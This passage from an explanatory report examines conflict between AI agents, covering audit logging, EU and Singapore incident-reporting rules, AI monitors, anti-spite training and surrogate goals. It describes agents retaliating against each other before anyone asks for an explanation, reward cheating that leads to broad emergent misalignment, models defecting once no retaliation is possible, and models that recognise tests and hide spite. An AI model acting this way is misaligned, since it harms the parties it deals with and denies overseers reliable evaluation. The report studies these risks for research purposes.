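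The supplier ships the servers. On Friday the hospital's payment agent rejects the invoice, the supplier's credit agent suspends the hospital's account, and the hospital's purchasing agent cancels every other order with the supplier. Both organisations wanted to trade, but they are now punishing each other, and each has evidence in its log that the other started it.

| Question | Record that answers it | Who has it |
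|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Identifier of the running copy that replied "confirmed" | Hospital |
| For whom? | Register linking that copy to the purchasing department | Hospital |
| On what authority? | History of the spending limit, and when the agent last checked it | Hospital |
| After which message? | The offer to "hold" the servers, as sent and as received | Both, and perhaps the marketplace |
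| What did the hospital's monitor see? | An invoice with no matching order | Hospital |
| What did the supplier's monitor see? | A confirmed order with no payment | Supplier |

An investigator first has to match the two copies of each message, which is much easier if they share an identifier. The recorded times may still differ. The confirmation appears in the hospital's log at 10:02, two minutes after the manager cut the limit. The supplier's clock runs five minutes slow, so the confirmation appears in its log at 9:57, when the agent still had authority to spend $18,000. Each time supports the side that recorded it, but a timestamp from the marketplace could resolve the dispute.

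Each side could also sign its records cryptographically and send them to the marketplace as events happen. This would stop either side from quietly changing its account later, though it wouldn't prove that the account is true. The agents could log how they interpreted each message as well, which would help explain the confusion over "hold". These logs would be weaker evidence than the messages themselves, because a language model's written reasoning doesn't always match what led to its action.

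The combined records show that no single party was to blame. The dispute arose from an outdated limit and an ambiguous word, and both organisations' agents retaliated before anyone asked for an explanation. The records also show that neither side meant to cheat, which could end the dispute if both sides receive them before the retaliation has gone too far. In Fearon's terms, the records replace each side's unverifiable claims with evidence that both can check.

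Catching the mistake earlier would be cheaper. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents state the terms in a fixed format before a deal becomes binding. One agent would have written "reservation" and the other "order", so the marketplace's software could have stopped the deal at 10:02.

### What Singapore and the European Union ask for

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, treats logging and monitoring as core components of an agent, alongside its model and tools. It advises organisations to divide responsibilities clearly with their suppliers and to require human approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions. It also advises them to check that this approval still works, for example by tracking how often people override the agent. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework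 for Agentic AI*, the original January version also called for ways to report agent failures. But the framework is only guidance, so it can't oblige a company to report an incident to the government or share its logs with another company.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains. They report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider must report once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher,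 according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

The 2026 amendments delayed much of the system on which this duty depends. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the full rules for high-risk systems no longer start on 2 August 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that negotiators agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Omnibus Talks Lock in Fixed Deadlines* gives 2 August 2028. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before these dates, even if lawmakers left its own starting date unchanged. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than six and a half years before the earlier of the two new dates.

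Since August 2025, a separate duty has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act partly covers incidents involving several providers' agents. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), includes incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "indirectly" seems to cover harm that one company's system causes through another's. But each provider reports on its own system, and Article 73 doesn't require providers to combine their logs. If each log shows normal behaviour, the providers may all miss the causal link that would oblige them to report.

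The hospital's dispute would not qualify, because buying servers isn't a high-risk use under the Act and nobody suffered serious harm. Near misses don't qualify either, although they could reveal dangerous interactions before anyone is hurt. Reid and colleagues note that companies often keep such failures to themselves to protect their reputations. Aviation offers a possible model, since American pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

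### Whether companies will keep compatible records

In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting on research priorities for AI safety. It led to an agreement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Huawei and ByteDance. They saw the most agreement on how to identify agents and much less progress on detecting and remedying harm. Most monitoring tools still work only inside one company's system, though common formats for recording agents' activity are emerging.

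The contributors warned that agent providers may not settle on common standards, or may not follow them. Some popular agents already ignore robots.txt, a website file listing the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Under the guidance published with the agreement, whoever runs the system that coordinates the agents is responsible for keeping records consistent across organisations. That works in a marketplace, but two companies whose agents deal directly may have no such operator.

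In *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) call fragmentation into incompatible systems the most consequential systemic risk facing AI agents. They are arguing for their own field to lead the work, so this ranking deserves some caution. But companies do have less reason to agree on a log format than on a message format, because a company may avoid blame if nobody else can read its logs. So marketplaces and large customers will probably have to require compatible records from the companies they do business with.

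### Privacy, trade secrets and control of the records

Agents' messages can contain personal information that nobody meant to share. Reid and colleagues cite a test in which language models summarising meetings leaked private information in about 40% of cases, despite instructions to protect it. Anyone who collects agents' messages to monitor safety would also collect any private information leaked in them.

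The logs would also contain trade secrets. The hospital's log shows the most it was willing to pay, which the supplier could use in their next negotiation. If competitors could read each other's logs, they could fix prices more easily, much as the government accused landlords of doing with RealPage's software.

Companies can limit what they reveal by keeping their full records and giving a third party only a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if anyone edits the record. After an incident, the investigator asks for the relevant records and checks them against the fingerprints. Fingerprints can't reveal a dangerous pattern as it develops, so companies also have to share some information continuously. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customers' data.

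Sharing also tends to put the records in one place, because a central log requires fewer agreements. Ten companies that share logs pair by pair need 45 agreements, and 100 companies need 4,950. With a central log, each company needs only one. But whoever runs the log can watch everyone's business. A marketplace that sells its own goods could use the records to undercut the other sellers on it, and a government could demand the records so it can track people it dislikes. Splitting the records among several custodians, and opening them only after an incident, would reduce this danger but slow investigations.

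Rival states would probably refuse a central log, since each would fear the other could use it for spying. Special hardware might eventually let them confirm what software a computer is running without seeing its data, but engineers still have to make this efficient and build it into data centres.

### Too many messages for people to read

People can read only a small fraction of what agents write. The agents in the OpenAI incident described earlier exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks. Reviewers also tire and start approving things by reflex. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring this by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers fall behind, the organisation should slow or pause its less important agents.

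AI monitors could read everything, but they would also raise false alarms. Suppose agents in a marketplace have a million exchanges a day, of which ten are harmful. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days. Suppose instead that an AI monitor reads them, catching nine of the ten harmful exchanges and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 1,009 alarms a day, of which fewer than one in 100 would be real. If each alarm takes a person five minutes to check, eleven people working eight-hour days could check them all.

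Adding a second AI monitor might help less than expected. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If two monitors each missed one harmful exchange in ten and their errors were independent, together they would miss one in 100. If the second missed half of what the first missed, they would miss one in 20. The Singapore agreement raises a related concern about AI developers, which already use AI to oversee other AI systems. People may no longer understand how the oversight works, and nobody has verified that the overseers are reliable.

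AI monitors could protect secrets better than human investigators, because an AI monitor could read both sides' full logs and report only whether an agent had exceeded its authority or misunderstood a message. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, as they would an AI mediator. But cheap AI monitoring removes a practical limit on surveillance, because a government or marketplace would no longer need thousands of people to read everyone's messages.

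The main advantage of AI monitors is speed. In the hospital's case, a monitor could have detected the two meanings of "hold" before the servers left the warehouse. But a monitor that could cancel deals by itself would cancel about 1,000 harmless ones a day in the example above. A sensible compromise would let the monitor delay a shipment or an account suspension for an hour while a person checks, but allow only people to cancel deals.

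## Training AI systems to be less prone to conflict

An AI monitor can hold back a shipment only if the agents trade through a system that the monitor can control, and trading halts and fines have the same limit. Work on an AI system's dispositions is meant to change how the system behaves wherever it acts.

### When work on conflict would make a difference

Clifton and colleagues argue that technical work aimed specifically at conflict adds to alignment work only if two conditions hold. First, capable AI systems would otherwise sometimes fight despite the losses. Second, alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary to prevent those fights. If alignment guaranteed peace and were the only way to get it, researchers who wanted peace should work on alignment instead.

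They count only conflicts that none of the owners would endorse after careful thought. If a government orders an unjustified attack and its AI system obeys, the government is at fault, and this kind of training isn't meant to correct that.

Very capable systems might avoid destructive fights without help, for instance by letting rivals inspect copies of them. Clifton doubts this will always work, even late in a takeoff, because a complex system's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that take a lot of compute. Openness also doesn't prevent systems from making commitments that clash. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, points out that two AI systems may each lock in a demand before either can verify what the other has done. They could promise to withdraw their demands if they clash, but a rival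 that knew of such a promise could safely demand more.

At least the early systems would probably fight sometimes. It is harder to judge whether alignment would stop them, because an aligned system should ask its overseers before doing anything as drastic as starting a war. Clifton and colleagues describe several ways in which asking could fail. The system may already have committed itself to a design that can't make believable promises, its advice may have gradually distorted what the overseers want, or a catastrophe may have left nobody to ask. In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. The rule is sensible, but if a war wiped out humanity, the system could never change its values, even to reduce the harm from later conflicts.

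An aligned system could also misunderstand its overseers. Human negotiators often overestimate how much one side must lose for the other to gain, and a system that learns from their behaviour may copy the mistake.

The best objection to doing this work now is that aligned AI assistants could later do it much faster. Clifton and colleagues largely accept this and conclude that people should focus on problems that can't wait, such as keeping early systems from making commitments they can't undo. DiGiovanni already plans to delegate research questions to AI, but reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

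The remaining possibility is that alignment fails but people can still make the resulting system less prone to conflict. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and research on it has focused mainly on spite.

### How training could produce spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This definition includes vengefulness and hatred of a particular group, but not punishing cheats only to deter them.

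The simplest way training could favour spite is through selection for relative performance. Suppose a developer trains agents in pairs. If an agent shares information with its partner, both score 10, but if it misleads its partner, it scores 7 and the partner scores 3. Sharing wins if the developer keeps the agents with the highest scores overall, but misleading wins if the developer keeps the higher scorer in each pair, because sharing only produces a tie. After many such contests, an agent might learn to work out what others want and prevent it, since one general rule is simpler than a separate habit for each contest.

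Games with a winner and a loser create a related problem, because training on them can't favour a harmless desire to win over a spiteful desire to make the opponent lose. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), for example, trains language agents in two-player social games, typically with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The two players' rewards always add up to zero, so both motives lead to the same best moves and earn the same reward. This doesn't show that such agents become spiteful, and the paper didn't set out to test whether they do.

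Macé and colleagues describe other ways AI systems could become prone to conflict. In a game like Chicken, opponents swerve for a driver who seems to enjoy crashes, so a taste for harm can benefit an agent by changing how others act. An agent that imitates people may copy their pointless revenge. Training can also leave a harsh punishment uncorrected. For example, agents might cooperate because any betrayal would end cooperation forever. If no agent betrays another during training, the punishment never happens and the developer never sees that it is excessive.

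A developer who wanted to prevent spite could change the training in stages:

1. Judge agents by their own scores, not by whether they beat their partners.
2. Replace winner-and-loser games with tasks that teach the same skills, except where a safety method depends on competition.
3. Remove examples of needless retaliation from the human data.
4. Search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour in the trained system, and penalise it there.

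The last step requires a way to tell spite from useful punishment. An agent that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit, so a developer can't just penalise all retaliation. An agent may be spiteful if it accepts a loss to harm a cheat it will never meet again, when nobody else will find out. But it might also do this out of a habit of punishing cheats, which usually deters cheating. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks good tests.

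Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have run the most direct experiment, which tested whether training in games with a fixed total reward makes models spiteful in other settings. The Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) described the experiment as unpublished, and the list of publications in the Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) doesn't include it. The main empirical claim behind this work therefore still lacks public evidence.

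Indirect evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which models that learn one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as cheating to obtain a reward, can become malicious much more generally. The Center's researchers helped to discover this and led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the bad behaviour. The model is then less likely to show it when nobody asks. These results make it more plausible that a few competitive training tasks could have broad effects, and that a simple change in training could prevent them. However, a malicious character in a chatbot is not the same as a stable preference for harming rivals.

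### Giving threats a harmless target

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that an owner gives an AI agent so that others will threaten it instead of something the owner values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses to give in and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

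Suppose a threatener demands 30 units and threatens to destroy 50 units of what the target values. The target's agent gives in 90% of the time. Otherwise it refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, losing 10 units itself.

| Average per threat | Real target | Surrogate target |
|---|---|---|
| Target hands over | 27 | 27 |
| Threatener destroys | 5 | 0 |
| Target's total loss | 32 | 27 |
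| Threatener's net gain | 26 | 26 |

The target's expected loss from carried-out threats falls from 5 to zero, but the bargain is unchanged. A surrogate goal therefore removes the destruction, which matters most when the threat is something like a war. It doesn't stop extortion, so most of the target's loss in this example remains.

The threatener must believe that the agent cares about the surrogate. Suppose the threatener is 95% sure of this, and thinks that otherwise the agent would ignore the harmless threat. Even if the threatener lost nothing by carrying out that threat, it would gain only 25.65 on average (95% of 27), less than the 26 from a real threat. The agent could change this by giving in to real threats only 80% of the time. A real threat would then be worth 22 to the threatener, and the harmless one about 24.2, even if the threatener lost the full 10 when carrying it out. But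 a threatener who has never heard of surrogate goals would go on making real threats and would carry them out twice as often.

The surrogate also must not encourage threats. Burning one's own money is usually legal, while sabotage can lead to a lawsuit, so a threatener might threaten to burn money more often than it would threaten sabotage. If it made twice as many threats, the target would hand over 54 instead of 27 and end up worse off than before. The target's owner, knowing that only burnt money is at stake, may also instruct the agent to refuse more often, which gives the threatener a reason to return to real threats. DiGiovanni suggests that the order of decisions may therefore matter. An agent that already cares about the surrogate has a reason to keep its demands moderate, but an owner who sets the demands first, expecting the surrogate to absorb any damage, does not.

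Finally, the goal has to last. An AI system that designs its own successor might leave out a goal that looks useless, and the successor's rivals would notice that it was missing.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money that the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers had the models answer each version 20 times to compare how often the models gave in.

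The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second used *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples. The researchers recorded how GPT-3.5 responded to real threats and trained it to respond the same way to matching surrogate threats. The third method had three steps, split between separate conversations. The model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote it as the corresponding real threat, and then responded to the rewrite without seeing the original. The fourth method added fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

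Fine-tuning matched the responses best, and the three-step method was nearly as good. The prompt did much worse, just as a constitution in the prompt did little to reduce collusion in the Cournot market. The separate conversations probably help because a model that knows the threat is harmless has an obvious reason to refuse.

A surrogate goal should change nothing else about an agent. For example, Bob wouldn't want his agent to spend his money on a campaign against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers tested the models on 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they didn't. It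 also made Claude 3 Opus perform worse on standard tests, apparently because the model refused more questions.

The behaviour held in 32 scenarios that the fine-tuned models hadn't seen in training. But these were short written scenarios of the same kind as the training examples, always about burning money, and the models date from about 2024. The default behaviour was also partly artificial, because the researchers added instructions to correct how the models responded to threats. Without these instructions, some models were inclined never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

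The experiment also had no threatener, which is the larger gap. It shows that a target can respond to both kinds of threat in the same way, but the method succeeds only if an opponent notices this, believes it and chooses the harmless threat. The three-step method may be easier for an opponent to inspect than a trained goal because its steps are ordinary software, but it is also easier for the owner to switch off.

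Real disputes also offer more choices than giving in or refusing. Bob could answer hostile advertisements with his own campaign, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals belong to a wider class that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer named *safe Pareto improvements* in 2021. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained. Let *p* be the parties' original strategies, *f* the change, and *u*<sub>*i*</sub> party *i*'s payoff. The change is safe if *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*p*) for every party and every *p* under consideration.

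In the example above, the surrogate saves the target 5 if the threatener carries out 10% of its threats and 20 if it carries out 40%. Either way, the threatener gets the same as before. Nobody has to predict how often threats will fail or agree on what a fair demand would be, so two AI systems with incompatible ideas of fairness could both accept the change.

The guarantee depends on assumptions about how the parties behave. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) mentions a typical assumption that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way. For a surrogate goal, this means that the agent responds to burnt money exactly as it would to a real attack, which the experiment with the 101 scenarios tested.

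Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study promises that others can check afterwards by observation, including promises not to take certain actions. These require less transparency. A rival can see whether somebody has used a forbidden weapon, but would need access to an AI system to tell whether it cares about burnt money. Checking afterwards is of little use, though, if the first violation could disable the rival.

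### Leaving room to revise a commitment

The same idea can make a clash between commitments less damaging. In the running example, A has committed to demanding 70 out of 100 and B to demanding 50. These demands add up to more than 100, so the two sides fight, and A can expect 45 and B 25.

Each side could add a clause to its commitment before the two meet. DiGiovanni calls the result a renegotiation program:

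1. If the other side has no such clause, behave exactly as originally planned.
2. If it has one, still make the original demand.
3. If the demands clash, propose a less destructive outcome than fighting.
4. If both sides propose the same outcome, accept it.

They might agree, for example, to accept the result of a simulated war. Since A has a 60% chance of winning, A would expect 60 and B 40, and each would avoid losing 15 in a real fight. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

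But the generous fallback removes B's reason to accept A's demand, since accepting would leave B with 30 and a clash now gives it 40. The two sides could commit to bargain as if a real war still threatened, but such a commitment is hard to verify. Or they could choose a worse fallback that gives each side only what it would have had by accepting the other's demand. A would get 50, B would get 30, and they would throw away the remaining 20. Neither would gain by provoking a clash, and both would still do better than in a fight.

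DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, each agent would choose to join an arrangement that leaves no agent worse off than if it had conceded completely. The conditions are demanding. For example, each agent must be able to verify both what the other has committed to and what it would have done in response to different commitments. The proof also assumes that neither side commits first, which poorly describes a race to commit. Without such conditions, the sides might propose different fallbacks and then dispute which one to use.

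DiGiovanni also asks whether a side should demand what it would have demanded if the other side had refused to take part, or what it would have demanded if it had *known in advance* that the other side would refuse. An agent that demands 60 from everybody passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 when it expected no fallback. In that case the fallback has raised its demands, and rivals who never agreed to a fallback face a greater risk of conflict.

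These arrangements are still possible only if earlier systems haven't ruled them out. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) is a guide to designing such tests, and the Center has posted a brief report on its first attempts. The work is still mostly theoretical, and the Center said in its summer update that "very limited capacity" is holding it back.

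### Whether trained traits last

Training a model to be cooperative is of little use if later training removes the trait. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested whether a different trait, compassion for animals, would survive later training. Researchers had instilled it in a model before the final stage of training, and the model scored 60.2% on 30 English questions. The score fell to 35.7% after further training on general helpfulness. After training on programming instead, it was 65.2%, which is not a significant change. Developers train nearly every commercial model to be helpful, so a trait instilled early could fade without anyone intending it. Testing the finished model would reveal the loss, at least for traits that a questionnaire can measure.

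Cooperation also varies between finished models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games in 51,906 trials. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and which developer made a model predicted its rate better than anything else. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. GPT-5 Nano is a small model, so its size may explain part of the drop in OpenAI's rate.

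These figures suggest that training has a large effect on cooperation, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to shape it. They also suggest that developers aren't keeping cooperation steady between generations of agents, so a company that had tested one generation of a rival's agents couldn't rely on the next to behave the same way.

The final round of a repeated game shows whether a model cooperates only to avoid retaliation, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Anthropic's most advanced models still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round. Google's newest models cooperated until the final round, then always defected. Both companies' models would look cooperative in an ordinary test, but Google's would be much less reliable where no institution could police them.

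Some training methods produce cooperation that depends on the partner. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained against a varied mix of partners. They learned to infer each partner's behavior during a game and choose the response that earned them the most reward. This made them vulnerable to extortion, because giving in is often the best response to a partner that won't back down. When two such agents played each other, each pressured the other, and they ended up cooperating. An opponent that applied pressure but never yielded to it would presumably gain at their expense.

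### The case for trying even if alignment fails

In an essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden argues that people might still influence some traits of an AI system they had failed to align. Human values are complicated, and a system is unlikely to acquire them without very precise training. A lack of spite, or some wish for humans to do well, is much simpler, so many different training methods might produce it.

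Human evolution is a rough parallel. An observer of early humans could hardly have predicted everything that people would come to value, but might have guessed from how groups competed and cooperated that people would sometimes want to help or harm each other.

Finnveden also hopes for AI systems that value each additional resource less than the one before. Suppose a system's satisfaction equals the square root of the number of units it owns. An even chance of owning 100 units or nothing then gives it an average satisfaction of 5, the same as owning 25 units for certain. It would accept any settlement above 25 units, while a system that valued every unit equally would reject anything below 50.

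Macé and colleagues add that preferences may last longer than other traits, because an agent generally tries to protect what it wants. In their account, training first produces a collection of crude motives, which later become a fixed goal. The system then realizes that it is in training and behaves well so that its developers will release it. To affect the goal, developers would have to influence the crude motives before that point. They would also need to predict which motives a training method will produce and what goal those motives will become, and nobody can yet do either reliably. If early motives turn out to have no lasting effect, developers could still try to influence the final goal by choosing less competitive rewards.

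Finnveden doubts that ordinary fine-tuning would be enough. It may improve a system's behaviour only in the kinds of situation that developers can create, and a misaligned system with real power would face very different ones. A trait that appears without much targeted training seems more likely to persist in those situations. Finnveden therefore suggests, as a last resort, training several models under different conditions and releasing the one that does best on tests of the desired traits.

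This plan could fail if models recognise the tests and hide their spite. Suppose 14 of 20 candidate models are spiteful, and half of those hide it when tested. Then 13 models pass, 6 of which lack spite, so testing raises the chance of choosing a model without spite from 30% to 46%. If all 14 hid it, testing would not raise the chance at all. More capable models tend to recognise tests more often, so the method may be weakest for the systems that matter most. Finnveden acknowledges that the method would probably fail, partly for this reason.

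A less conflict-prone system may also get worse deals. In the earlier example, moderate spite raised the smallest share that A would accept from 45 to 55. If a rival learns that A's developers have removed the spite, it can offer 45 instead. The system that accepts anything above 25 is even easier to exploit. Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because rivals may not know how spiteful a system is or may have already fixed their demands. They also note that if the system is misaligned, people have less reason to mind it getting a poor deal. But a company that expects its system to stay aligned will mind, and has some reason to leave the spite in, or at least to let rivals think it is there.

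A surrogate goal leaves each side's bargaining power unchanged, so a company loses nothing by adopting one before its competitors do. But it protects nobody until rivals can see enough of the AI system to believe it has that goal. Removing spite, by contrast, can reduce conflict even if rivals never hear about it.

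## Which work pays off under slow and fast takeoff

A developer can remove spite from its own AI system without a treaty, a court or a rival's consent. This is one reason to favor disposition work in a fast takeoff, when there may be no time to get anyone's consent.

Work on institutions should pay off mainly under slow takeoff, because institutions take years to adopt and need people to run them, and a fast takeoff removes both the time and the people. Work on AI systems' dispositions should matter more under fast takeoff, because a disposition is present wherever the system runs and operates at the system's speed.

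This argument leaves out the date when takeoff begins. Suppose a law proposed in January 2027 takes four years to come into force. If a slow takeoff starts in mid-2027 and lasts three years, it ends before the law applies. If a fast takeoff starts in 2035 and lasts three months, the law has already applied for four years. Once a fast takeoff is under way, it is too late to start institutional work, and measures that need a person to act are too slow. Measures that were finished earlier and run automatically can still work.

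### How long each lever takes

| Lever | Adoption time in a dated case | Response time | Who must agree | Works without live human mediation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic halts | 35 months, from the Flash Crash (May 2010) to price bands (April 2013) | Seconds or less | Market operator and usually a regulator | Yes, until the trigger needs changing |
| Agent-to-agent standards | 11 months, from A2A's release (April 2025) to version 1.0 (March 2026) | Immediate | Companies on both sides | Mostly |
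| Rules for groups of agents | No dated case outside experiments | Seconds | Platform operator or the agents' owner | Yes, if software enforces them |
| Crisis channels | 10 months, from the Cuban missile crisis (October 1962) to the hotline (August 1963) | Minutes to hours | Both governments | No |
| Norms for AI in diplomacy | 25 months, from the American policy on human control of nuclear weapons (October 2022) to the joint statement with China (November 2024) | Minutes to days | One government for some norms, both for others | Rarely |
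| Liability | 50 months, from the Product Liability Directive's proposal (September 2022) to its application (December 2026) | Deters in advance, but judgments take years | Legislature | Yes during an incident, no afterwards |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | 79 months, from the EU AI Act's proposal (April 2021) to its main high-risk rules (December 2027) | Seconds for software alarms, days for legal reports | Platform operator or legislature | Alarms yes, reports no |
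| Disposition work | 9 months, from the discovery of emergent misalignment (February 2025) to Anthropic's reported use of inoculation prompting (November 2025) | Close to zero | Each developer, and sometimes its rivals | Yes, if the trait lasts |

The comparison is rough because these cases start from different kinds of event, but it suggests that institutions don't always take years to set up. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline within ten months because they had just come close to nuclear war, and companies agreed on A2A quickly because they expected to profit from it. The slowest cases are European laws, which imposed costs on companies and needed the agreement of many governments.

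Regulators can also adopt a crude version of a rule long before a careful one. The SEC approved trial pauses for individual shares within weeks of the Flash Crash, almost three years before price bands replaced them. It could act that quickly because it already had authority over the exchanges, whereas no comparable body has authority over two rival states' AI agents.

Successful cases alone give too hopeful a picture, though. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in the same month as the Product Liability Directive, but gave up on it more than two years later. Disposition work has had similar failures. Researchers were writing about surrogate goals by 2018, but no major developer has announced using them.

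Not all institutions need people to run them. Crisis channels and most diplomatic norms do, but trading halts, message checks and automatic fines can act when no one is available to respond.

### How fast AI is improving

METR tracks AI progress by *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

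At that rate, horizons would grow about eightfold in the 11 months A2A took to reach version 1.0. In the 50 months between the Product Liability Directive's proposal and its application, they would double 14 times, growing by a factor of about 16,000. The trend isn't reliable that far ahead, but lawmakers who write a rule around today's agents still can't expect it to fit the agents it will eventually govern.

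The doubling time looks fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the estimates of human completion time could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Current models are past the easy range, so it can't explain their recent gains.

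It is less clear how far these gains carry over to work that a computer can't easily check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Still, newer models have improved on this task from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

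*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, benchmarks implied time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Part of the gap may come from internal tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses.

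An AI agent gets much clearer feedback from trying to break into a computer system, where it either gets in or doesn't, than from judging whether a rival government is bluffing. AI may therefore operate in cyberspace faster than people can follow, while people still conduct nearly all diplomacy. During that period, the world would need automatic defences against cyberattacks and working crisis channels for governments in dispute over them.

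### Short timelines and fast takeoff

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate.

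The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates from these figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Under even the most aggressive of its earlier models, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was below 4%. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If both milestones fell in 2027, they would be months apart at most, which would be a fast takeoff.

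Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that an early takeoff need not be fast. METR's findings make it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which in turn produces better AI. If each improvement leads to another 80% as large, the improvements shrink, and together they add up to five times the first. If each is 120% as large as the last, they keep growing.

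Limited computing power could weaken the loop, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, however many they have. Davidson thinks the recent speed-up rules out the strongest version of this objection, since extra AI labour has helped without a matching increase in computing power. But the limit could still appear later. Davidson concludes that the question "still could go either way", and expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop fades. Six years of progress would then take two or three years. That is still a slow takeoff by definition, but it is much too fast for a law that takes as long as the EU AI Act did.

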